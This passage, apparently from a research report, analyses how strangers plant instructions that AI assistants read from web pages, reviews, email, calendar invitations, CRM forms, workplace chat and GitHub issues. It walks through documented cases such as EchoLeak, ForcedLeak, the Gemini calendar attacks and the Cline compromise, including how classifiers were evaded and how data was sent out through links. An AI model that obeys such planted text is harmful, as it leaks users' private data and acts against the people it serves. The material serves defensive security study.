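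Losing these cues may also make models more likely to follow planted instructions. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed them in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML.

### What screenshots and accessibility trees keep

Some agents work from screenshots instead. A screenshot preserves the layout, so the model can see that a passage sits in a comment box beneath somebody's name and picture. It also leaves out whatever the browser isn't displaying, so a spoiler or collapsed reply should stay out of it until someone opens it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can find a button, whereas one that reads the page's structure may receive text that is hidden or off-screen. However, Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet could read text in an image even when the text was too faint for a person to notice, and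 treated it like the user's own question.

The accessibility tree is an outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. It lists headings, links, buttons and text, with a role for each. In the forum post from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the tree kept the heading, the boundary of the article and a line beginning "Submitted by". The tree is also compact. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field that took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. It also warns that many sites haven't done the work needed for a complete tree, so parts of the page may be missing or in a confusing order. How reliably the tree shows who wrote something therefore depends on how well the site is labelled.

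A page's full HTML usually contains the most evidence of who wrote its text. Villa and Tan sort that text by four kinds of author: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and outsiders such as advertisers. They sampled over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from more than 1,500 popular sites. Only 1.2% lay on the path through the page's structure to something an agent could click or fill in. Software that still has this structure can therefore usually work out what a button does without reading any stranger's text.

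Even a page's HTML does not record who wrote each part of it. Many pages load advertisements and other material from outside companies. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of the elements from these companies to the site itself. His system, INTACT, corrects this by tracing which company's script created each element.

That wouldn't identify Sam, however, because Iqbal trusts what the site's own server delivers, and a marketplace normally stores its reviews there. INTACT limits the damage differently, by showing the model one element at a time, so a review's words can't influence its decision about the checkout button.

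### How often website chatbots take in customer reviews

Kaya and colleagues studied this path on real websites, looking at the chatbots that small businesses add with plugins, which are ready-made extensions that connect a site to a commercial language model. They chose 17 plugins, seven for the publishing system WordPress and ten for any site, and searched a public archive of the web for pages that used them. They found 10,417 such sites in the archive's August 2024 edition and 17,474 in its April 2025 edition. Some of these chatbots were broken or switched off. The team checked 200 sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125.

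The researchers then installed the plugins on a test site and filled it with product pages from popular shops. Fifteen of the 17 had a tool that collected the site's text, including third-party content such as customer reviews. These tools mostly stripped out the HTML structure and kept all the visible text. Many collected the text again on a schedule, so a new review could reach the chatbot without any action by the shop. One plugin could also copy the page a visitor was viewing directly into the context.

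The plugins differed in the role they gave this text. Seven inserted it as a system message, the role with the most authority, which gave a customer's review the same rank as the shop's own instructions. Four presented it as the chatbot's words and three as the user's. Only one used the tool role, which models are trained to trust least. For most of the commercial plugins, the team couldn't see the role and inferred it from the chatbot's answers, so a few of these classifications could be wrong.

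To check whether this happened in practice, the team randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of the 100 shops, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. For ethical reasons, the researchers planted nothing. They asked the chatbot at each of those 36 shops about existing reviews, for example why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots gave specific details from the reviews.

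That is 13% of the sample, or 36% of the shops that displayed reviews. The researchers think it is an underestimate, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers. But the sample was small, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 8% to 21%, and every shop in it used the same plugin. The paper's summary applies the 13% to e-commerce websites in general, which the sample can't support. The result also shows only that the chatbots read the reviews, not that they would follow instructions in them.

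The team separately tested whether chatbots would obey a hostile comment, using a simulated shop built from 35 of a bottle maker's product pages. The comment was meant to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the results to a customer who had asked about something else. The researchers wrote it so that the chatbot would retrieve it, then ran the test ten times on each of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With a basic system prompt and no markers around the retrieved text, the attack worked in about 40% of runs when the software added the text to the system prompt, and in 13% when it used the tool role. Newer models may give different rates, but the comparison shows how much a plugin's design can matter when the models and comment stay the same.

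The study also found that eight plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, allowed direct injection by letting a visitor forge earlier messages in the conversation, including system messages. Forging these messages made several attacks three to eight times as effective. A successful attack could also do more as the chatbots gained tools. By April 2025, the team had found 144 chatbots from the most popular plugin with tools switched on, including 42 with tools built by the site's own developers for tasks such as tracking orders.

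As a remedy, Kaya and colleagues built UGCBuster, which examines the HTML before an extractor discards it. It groups text by its position in the page's structure and uses a language model to look for signs of user-generated content, such as usernames and timestamps. The shop can then exclude those parts. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. However, the model reads some of the users' text, so an attacker could try to mislead it with a review.

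The researchers reported the problem with reviews to the makers of the two most widely used plugins. Neither had acted by the time the paper appeared.

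## Who can write to a user's inbox, calendar, tickets and code?

Outsiders can't read a user's inbox, but anyone who knows the address can add to it. Calendars, sales databases, support queues, workplace chat and bug trackers are similar. An assistant that reads these sources can often access the user's own data too, so a planted instruction can do more damage there than on a web page.

| Source | Who can usually write to it | What may limit them |
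|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Spam filters |
| Calendar | Anyone who knows the address | A setting that holds back some invitations |
| Shared document | Anyone who can share a file with the user or edit one they already use | The employer's sharing rules |
| Customer-enquiry form | Any visitor to the company's website | Length limits and checks on the form |
| Support ticket | Any customer, often by email | Sometimes a customer login |
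| Workplace chat | Any member of the workspace | The employer's control of membership |
| Public code repository | Usually anyone with a free account | Settings on who can start automated tasks |

Most of the documented cases are demonstrations by security researchers on their own accounts or test systems. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, which is a reason to be careful with their claims about how severe the attacks are. One case, involving the coding tool Cline, was a real attack.

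### Email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but an email from any sender could reach the model because Copilot searches the mailbox, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

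The email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions, so the researchers worded their instructions as a request to the human recipient and didn't mention an AI. Copilot then had to retrieve the email. The researchers didn't know exactly how its search worked, so they wrote one long email with sections on many office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. A question about any of those topics could bring up the instructions.

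Once in the context, the text made Copilot choose the most sensitive information there and put it in the address of an image. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers but had missed one way of writing them. It also limited which sites the page could load images from, but one permitted site was a Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. The employee's browser requested the image through this service, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

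Aim calls this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't need to open the email or follow a link, although they did need to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. An earlier Copilot flaw, which *Trust No AI* (2024) dates to February 2024, also began with an email but required the victim to click a link.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. They add that Copilot now strips this kind of link and image from outside material, and that organisations can reportedly restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Microsoft said no customers were affected. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures how often the attack worked,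 and Ravia gives no success rate.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email directed the tool to find private data in the inbox and open a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

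### Calendar invitations and shared documents

A meeting invitation can put a stranger's words in a user's calendar before the user has replied. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used invitation titles to attack Google's Gemini assistants on the researchers' own accounts. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers suspect that most people keep the default. They also note that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which is a reason not to choose it. That option does little against a spouse, colleague or boss, whom the calendar already recognises.

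The attack started when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's central model directed several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices. These agents couldn't call each other, which should have confined the damage to the calendar. But the central model read the calendar agent's output, which included the planted title and its instruction to use another agent when the user next said something like "thanks".

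In the demonstrations, Gemini opened a window, switched on a boiler and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. It also opened a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings. An attack by email leaked the subject line of another message.

The paper counts 14 attacks. It relies on an earlier blog post for one, which plants false information in Gemini's memory, and presents phishing and a self-spreading email as extensions of its other demonstrations. It rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, although only ten of the 14 threats in its own list, or 71%, have those ratings. The likelihood part of each rating reflects how easy the attack is to launch. The researchers didn't measure how often each attack succeeded.

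Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users for confirmation before more sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly, and using classifiers to detect injections. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. The researchers estimate that their proposed defences would lower the risks to between very low and medium, but they didn't test those defences or Google's fixes.

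They give less evidence about shared documents. They list documents as a third route and say that a file's name can contain the planted instruction, but their detailed accounts are mostly about invitations and emails. Unlike an email, a shared document can change after the user has read it.

### Enquiry forms and support tickets

Some business systems exist to collect text from strangers. Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission as a possible sale. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of who fills it in. The form's description field holds about 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability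 in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025).

Noma Security found that instructions in this field could make Agentforce leak customer data. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), which gives its severity as 9.4. The planted text sits among the company's other records and has no effect until an employee asks the agent about the enquiry. The attack also used a web domain that Salesforce's restrictions still allowed after its registration had expired, so an attacker could have acquired it.

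By 8 September, Salesforce had secured the domain and stopped its agents from sending data to untrusted addresses, as Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports. Both changes limit where data can go, but outsiders can still write in the form, which is meant for them to fill in.

Support tickets work in much the same way. A customer writes by form or email, and an assistant may read the message alongside order histories and staff notes. But companies often have an assistant sort every new ticket or draft a reply to it, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask a question that leads the assistant to the ticket. The clearest evidence about automatic sorting comes from software projects, which use it for bug reports.

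### Workplace chat

An outsider normally can't post in a company's chat, so the attacker has to be an employee, a contractor or someone who has taken over an account. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed how such a person could exploit Slack AI, which answers questions using the messages in a company's workspace. Slack AI searched the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user had never joined.

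In the demonstration, a user had stored an API key, which is a password for software, in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages. It then displayed a false error with a link to log in again, and the link's address contained the key. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker.

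Slack AI's answer cited the user's own message as its source, but not the attacker's. In a second demonstration, which used a phishing link, it did cite the attacker's message. Users therefore couldn't rely on the citations to find out who had influenced an answer.

Slack initially called the evidence insufficient and said it intended any member to be able to search public channels. This explains why the attacker's message was readable, but the harm came from what the message could make Slack AI do with someone else's private data. SC Media reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings.

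Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor hadn't tested this but warned that an employee might download a PDF containing planted text and then upload it to Slack. The outsider who wrote the PDF wouldn't need a Slack account, and the file would appear under the employee's name.

### Issues and comments on public code

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public code repository, or propose a change to the code, called a pull request. A developer's assistant may read these while also having access to the developer's private repositories.

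Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the danger using GitHub's own connector for AI assistants. The researchers set up a fictional user with one public repository and several private ones, and planted an instruction in an issue on the public one. They then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent copied private information, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public pull request.

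Claude Desktop, the application they used, asks for confirmation before each action by default, but Invariant says many users choose "always allow". GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone, because its connector was only doing what the user had authorised. Invariant recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session.

Other projects run agents automatically when someone opens an issue. The repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, used one to sort new issues. Each issue's title and text went into the agent's prompt, and the agent had permission to edit issues and access to several keys. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how Aikido Security tested this setup on a private copy with test credentials. A planted instruction made the agent write its keys into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them in the public repository. Google fixed the problem within four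 days.

Daelman says the same pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but that only some of the workflows have a confirmed route to exploitation. By default, similar tools from Anthropic and OpenAI run only for people who can already edit the repository. A project can turn this protection off, and has a reason to if it wants help with bug reports from strangers. In Aikido's tests of Anthropic's tool, turning the protection off almost always made it possible to leak a powerful access key.

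Pull-request titles and comments can also carry injected instructions. In 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan used them against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid him rewards but published no security advisories, according to VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. As a result, other projects using these agents may not have known to check their settings.

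### The attack on Cline

Cline is a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. Its makers used another agent, running on Claude, to sort issues on Cline's public repository. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could start the sorting agent by opening an issue, and that agent could run commands and edit files.

Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that this arrangement had exposed Cline's releases since 21 December 2025. An instruction in an issue's title was enough to start an attack. The sorting agent couldn't publish software, but it could tamper with a cache of files that GitHub reuses between automated tasks. The task that published Cline's nightly test versions used the same cache, so an attacker could use it to steal publishing keys that also worked for the main releases.

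Khan demonstrated the injection on a copy of Cline's repository and, in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, denies openly testing it on the original. Someone else did try it there, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which reconstructs the events from public archives. On 28 January 2026, a user whose name imitated an official GitHub account opened an issue containing a planted instruction, then closed it and changed the title to "user error". Khan sent his last private warning on 7 February and got no answer. He published his findings two days later, and Cline fixed the vulnerability about 30 minutes after that.

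The fix didn't prevent the attack, because one of the publishing keys still worked. On 17 February, somebody used it to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) attributes the theft of the key to the issue title that a stranger planted. It reports about 4,000 downloads, though fewer people may have been affected than its own title suggests, since automated systems also download software. The attacker did little with this access, but could have put far more harmful code in the same release.

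### How these sources differ from public pages

The sender of an email chooses the victim and can tailor the text to that person's job or current project, whereas someone who plants text on a forum has to wait for a suitable assistant to read it. The sender can also count on the email arriving unless a spam filter blocks it.

In the exposure calculation, this brings the chance of placement close to 100%, but the chance of being read varies. An email may never match a question the user asks. An invitation is more likely to be read, because people often ask about their schedule, and an issue that automatically starts an agent is almost certain to be read.

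The attacker also leaves a trace. An email has a sender's address and server records, and a Slack message comes from an account that usually has an employee's name on it. GitHub's public archives preserved evidence of the Cline attacker's issue even after its title changed. However, a free email address or a new GitHub account may reveal little about its owner, and an investigator needs a reason to look. EchoLeak's planted text included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would have had no obvious reason to search for it.

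Private delivery also helps the attacker because nobody else sees the text. Customers and moderators can notice and report a strange review, but a strange email may have only one potential human reader, who may have asked an assistant to read it for them.

### How an assistant passes on a stranger's words

Assistants also write to the sources that they and other assistants read. When an assistant copies or paraphrases a stranger's text into a memory, summary or ticket, the stranger gains write access to that source through the assistant. This can be called second-order writing.

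Suppose a customer emails a kettle shop about a broken lid and adds, falsely, that the shop has already approved a full refund. An assistant summarises the email in a ticket as "Broken lid, full refund approved". The next day, a second assistant that handles payments reads the ticket, which looks like a note from the shop's own system and doesn't show that the claim came from the customer. The sender's address is still in the original email, but the second assistant may never open it.

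The first assistant in this example wrote a careless summary but didn't obey an instruction, so the problem wouldn't show up in a test that only counted obeyed instructions. As with stored memory, it also wouldn't show up in a list of account holders, because every customer who can send an email can influence the ticket.

Memory can carry the effect of an injection into later conversations. Gemini's Saved Info feature keeps facts and preferences between sessions. Nassi and colleagues describe a two-stage attack in which planted text takes over one session and then adds a saved item that influences later ones. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey test for attacks that persist between sessions, so there is little evidence about how well current defences handle them.

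Ordinary businesses already try to write to assistants' memories. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The companies' websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prefilled message. The message contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The count doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction.

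Nassi and colleagues propose blocking an assistant from changing its saved information after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. This applies the low-water-mark rule to memory and could stop a calendar invitation from leaving a permanent note there. It might not stop the summary buttons, because their text arrives as the user's own message before the assistant has read anything from outside. Recording the source of each saved item would help only if the software also recorded that a website had written the message. Otherwise, the memory would show that the user had asked the assistant to trust the company.

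## What does it cost to place text and keep it online?

Someone who wants to plant a single comment can usually open an account for free with their own email address or phone number. Prices matter more to an attacker who wants many accounts, expects to lose some, or doesn't want to use a phone number that can be traced to them. A market serves these attackers, and researchers have tracked its prices.

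### What accounts cost

Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone and open the account once the user enters it. Some businesses keep thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes sent to them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* describes how researchers identified 17 such sellers, ranked them by web traffic and chose a few of the largest that publish both prices and stock. A script records each seller's price for every combination of platform and country. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers with more codes available. At its launch in July 2024, the index covered 546 platforms and 198 regions.

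The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025, the same data that the team analysed in the journal *Science*:

| Average by country | Price | Average by platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
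| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. This only partly protects their residents, since an account on Facebook or Instagram can be registered in one country and used in another. Prices also vary between platforms within a country. The Jerusalem Post reports that a US number costs about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, thinks stricter vetting may explain the higher prices of messaging apps. Demand also affects prices, which rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram in the month before national elections. A high price is therefore only a rough sign that accounts on a platform are hard to create.

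A code doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large provider worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked over 90% of the time. If a buyer pays 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account costs about $1.24 at the lower success rate and less than 30 cents at the higher one.

Some sellers offer ready-made accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested seven platforms for a research centre accredited by NATO. In 2025, they found average prices of about one euro cent for an Instagram or X account, nine cents for Facebook and 72 cents for the Russian network VKontakte. All these prices had risen since 2024.

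### Costs other than money

These prices are for new accounts, which many sites restrict more than old ones. Stack Overflow, for example, requires 50 reputation points before a user can comment on other people's posts. Wikipedia restricts editing of some contentious articles to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. Many Reddit communities automatically hold back posts from accounts that are new or have a low score from other users' votes.

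An attacker can meet such a threshold by waiting and taking part, or by buying an account that someone else has aged. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, reports that prices rise with an account's age and its number of friends or followers, but doesn't say by how much. The attacker's own time may cost far more than the account. If a threshold takes two hours of ordinary posting to pass, and the attacker values an hour at $20, passing it costs $40, which is 400 times the average price of a verification for X.

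Rate limits, which cap how often an account can post, can also force someone posting a thousand comments to wait longer or use more accounts. They hardly affect someone posting only one. Platforms also block IP addresses linked to suspicious activity, so one failed registration can make the next one harder.

Identity checks also do more to stop large operations than small ones. In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to prove that a person was behind them. According to Jacobs, in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*, the triggers include unusually rapid posting. Users can respond with a passkey, a face scan or an outside identity service, though they may need government ID where the law requires age or identity checks, as in the UK. Reddit wants to confirm that a person is there without learning who they are. The check should make it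 more expensive to run hundreds of automated accounts, but a person who types one planted comment by hand would probably never see it, and could pass it honestly if they did.

Planting an instruction costs more for people with something to lose. If a marketplace seller has a shop worth $5,000 and a 1% chance of losing it over a planted instruction, the expected cost is $50. That is far more than the price of any account in the table, and a stranger with a throwaway account doesn't face it.

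### How long planted text stays up

Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users encounter them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Its updated AI systems also prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). These totals show that Reddit is trying to stop spam, but nobody can work out a planted comment's chance of surviving without knowing how much spam Reddit misses.

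*Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) collected Reddit comments and found that moderators removed them most often in the first three days. It then rechecked 452,000 comments more than two months after posting. Of those that had disappeared by then, about 93% had gone within a week, so a comment that survives its first week has passed most of the risk of removal. However, the figure covers removals for any reason, and it wouldn't include a planted instruction that no moderator noticed.

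Wikipedia's editors undo changes faster. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined 18 months of edits to the English edition and identified reversals by the phrases editors use when they undo a change. Editors made half of these reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day, but about 32% took more than an hour. The true times are probably somewhat longer, because the researchers assumed that each reversal undid the most recent edit, when it may have undone an older one. Here too, the data omit damage that nobody noticed.

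Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured survival directly, by buying fake comments, likes, shares, views and followers for 126 harmless posts of their own and then checking what remained:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought activity still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
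| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

On average, platforms removed about half the accounts, up from 13% in 2024, though the report gives two different figures for TikTok. Removing an account doesn't always remove its activity. Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts but none of the activity, and VKontakte left much of the activity from deleted accounts in place. An assistant that reads the page can still read any text left there, even if the account that posted it is gone.

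User reports made little difference. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. These results are only a loose guide to planted comments because they mix comments with likes and views. Bulk purchases also leave patterns that a detection system can find, such as thousands of accounts acting on the same few posts, while one person posting one comment does not.

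### Why harmless-looking text may last longer

Moderators may leave planted text online because it doesn't appear to break the rules. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* found that as few as 13 words on one page could be enough to make an AI-written report promote a product or business of the attacker's choice. The planted words read like an ordinary recommendation, and simple automated checks for unusual text didn't reliably find them. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* quotes one of the researchers, Tingwei Zhang, on why such text is hard to moderate. Real people recommend restaurants all the time, so a moderator can't ban a recommendation just because it might influence a language model.

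The researchers inserted these words into copies of Reddit pages as the assistant retrieved them and never posted them on Reddit itself, so their results can't show how long real moderators would have left the text up. The text was also advertising rather than a command. An instruction to forward somebody's email would look strange to any human who read it, so an attacker with that goal has to choose between explicit wording and wording that is likely to stay up.

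Adding promotional text in a later edit can also help it stay online. A moderator of a biohacking community on Reddit told 404 Media about a post that asked for cholesterol advice and included screenshots from an app. After the post had attracted replies, its author added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking. The moderator eventually deleted the thread, but the post had looked innocent when most people read it.

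Text deep in a long thread may also stay online because few people will see it and report it, though this is inferred rather than measured.

### An earlier version of the problem

Carlini and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to training data before AI assistants that read the web were common. Earlier researchers had shown that altering a tiny part of a model's training data could change the model's behaviour, but they mostly assumed that an attacker could get the altered data in. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do so, and what it would cost.

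Their first method uses lapsed domains. Some collections of training images are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Domains expire if their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each collection they studied. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,800 images at 0.15 cents each per year.

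Far fewer would be enough. The researchers trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of tests. They also bought a few lapsed domains from each of ten collections, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

The second method uses wiki edits. Developers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, called snapshots, and not on the live site. If a false edit is on the page when Wikipedia makes the snapshot, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could estimate when it would reach a given article, typically to within an hour. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and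 one who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change:

chance of inclusion = chance the edit is in time × chance nobody has undone it yet

The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

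An attacker targeting a snapshot needs the text to be online only when the snapshot is taken, but if assistants read the live page, the text works only while it's up. Each extra day then brings more readings, and deletion ends them unless the assistant uses a stored copy. Training also spreads the effect of any one passage through a model that may not be released for months. Text read live can affect an answer within seconds, and a single page can be enough because the text doesn't have to make up any particular share of a huge collection.

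A lapsed domain is still useful to an attacker in the live setting. Whoever buys it controls a site that other pages may still link to and that a company may have left on its list of approved sources.

These defences only partly work for an assistant that reads live pages. For image collections, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. Live pages are supposed to change, so this check would also reject honest updates. For Wikipedia, they suggested holding back each snapshot while editors correct it. An assistant could similarly read only versions of an article that had stood for a day. Going by the reversal times above, that would avoid about 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually catch, but the assistant would miss the day's news.

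### When does an attack pay?

An attacker who wants money will compare what an attack costs with what it earns. On average, it pays when:

readings × success rate × value per success > cost

An attacker breaks even when each success earns the cost divided by the expected number of successes. In an invented example, placing a comment costs $1, assistants read it 1,000 times, and 0.5% of those readings succeed. The attacker can expect five successes, so each must bring in $0.20.

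| Change to the example | Cost | Readings | Success rate | Value needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | 1,000 | 0.5% | $0.20 |
| Free account | $0 | 1,000 | 0.5% | $0 |
| Half an hour's work at $20 an hour | $11 | 1,000 | 0.5% | $2.20 |
| Seller with $50 at risk | $51 | 1,000 | 0.5% | $10.20 |
| Obscure page | $1 | 10 | 0.5% | $20 |
| Popular page | $1 | 100,000 | 0.5% | $0.002 |
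| Model that resists better | $1 | 1,000 | 0.005% | $20 |

An attack succeeds here only if the attacker gains something, and getting the assistant to obey may not be enough. The exposure calculation counted the user's loss instead. If a user wastes £20 on a bad kettle, the attacker may earn only a small commission, so an attack can do a lot of harm without being worth its cost to the attacker. Some attackers don't want money, though, and a prankster may happily spend a dollar on a single success.

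Moderation reduces the number of times the comment is read. Suppose the 1,000 readings are spread evenly over 100 days, at ten a day. If a moderator removes the comment after a week, the attacker gets 70 readings and needs $2.86 per success. Removal after a day raises this to $20, and removal after an hour raises it to $480. In this example, cutting the removal time from a week to an hour discourages the attacker more than multiplying the price of an account by 100.

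Comments that moderators miss can undo much of this. If moderators remove nine comments in ten after an hour but leave the tenth up for all 100 days, the attacker averages about 100 readings per comment, almost all from the one left up, and spends $1.99 per success. Catching 99 in 100 would raise that cost to about $19, so a platform in this position would gain more from finding the comments it misses than from deleting the obvious ones faster.

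Scale also helps the attacker by spreading the cost of writing and testing over many placements. Suppose a planted instruction takes $200 of work to write and test, and each placement costs $1. If the attacker places it once, they must earn $40.20 per success to break even. If they place it in 1,000 places, each with the same number of readings and success rate, they need only $0.24. But a thousand similar copies are much easier to detect than one, and a platform that finds the pattern can remove them all at once.

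Planted instructions aren't everywhere, even though placing them is cheap. Google offered an explanation in April 2026, when it wrote that attackers tend to act on "cost/benefit considerations". In its view, attackers used to see these attacks as exotic and difficult, and even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. In the calculation above, those are problems of labour, success rate and value, which a ten-cent account doesn't solve. Carlini and colleagues found something similar with image collections. Anyone could have poisoned one through lapsed domains for years for very little money, but they checked two collections and found no evidence that anyone had.

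Google expects attacks to grow because AI systems can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers are using AI agents to automate their work. Accounts can't get much cheaper, so any fall in cost would have to come mostly from labour. If an agent could do the half-hour's work in the table for a few cents, the value an attacker needs from each success would drop from $2.20 back to about $0.20.

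## How likely is an assistant to read the planted text?

A planted comment has no effect until an assistant reads it. The text can enter the assistant's context in three ways: a user opens the page and asks about it, a search step selects the page, or an agent comes across the text during a task.

### Three routes into the context

If the user opens a page and asks for a summary, the assistant will almost certainly read at least part of the page. But a comment at the bottom of a long thread may not reach the model, because the software may pass on only the first few thousand words or miss replies that load when someone scrolls. Demonstrations such as the Comet attack start with the page already open, so they leave out the attacker's wait for a user to visit it.

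When an assistant searches the web, its software, rather than the user, picks a few pages or passages from an enormous number, so most text on the web is very unlikely to be picked. But a comment on a page that search often returns could reach people who have never visited the site.

An agent may search, open a result, follow a link and then sort the reviews by lowest rating. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, points out that each retrieval step gives the agent another chance to read planted text. If an agent opens 20 pages, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a planted instruction, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one. The likelihood also depends on the task. An agent looking for common complaints about a kettle will go to the reviews, whereas one reordering the same kettle may go straight to the checkout.

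### Where a comment can drop out of a search

The model usually rewrites the user's question before searching. "Which kettle won't wake the baby?" might become two or three queries about quiet kettles and noise levels. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through their developer interfaces, using small models. The models wrote new queries for every answer, and ChatGPT's queries often included brands from its training data. An attacker therefore can't predict the exact words of the search, and the same question may bring up different pages the next day.

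The search engine then returns a ranked list. A new comment can't affect this list, or anything after it, until the engine revisits the page. Google also keeps some pages out of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) reports that Google excludes Reddit's adult communities from these summaries but includes them in the ordinary results.

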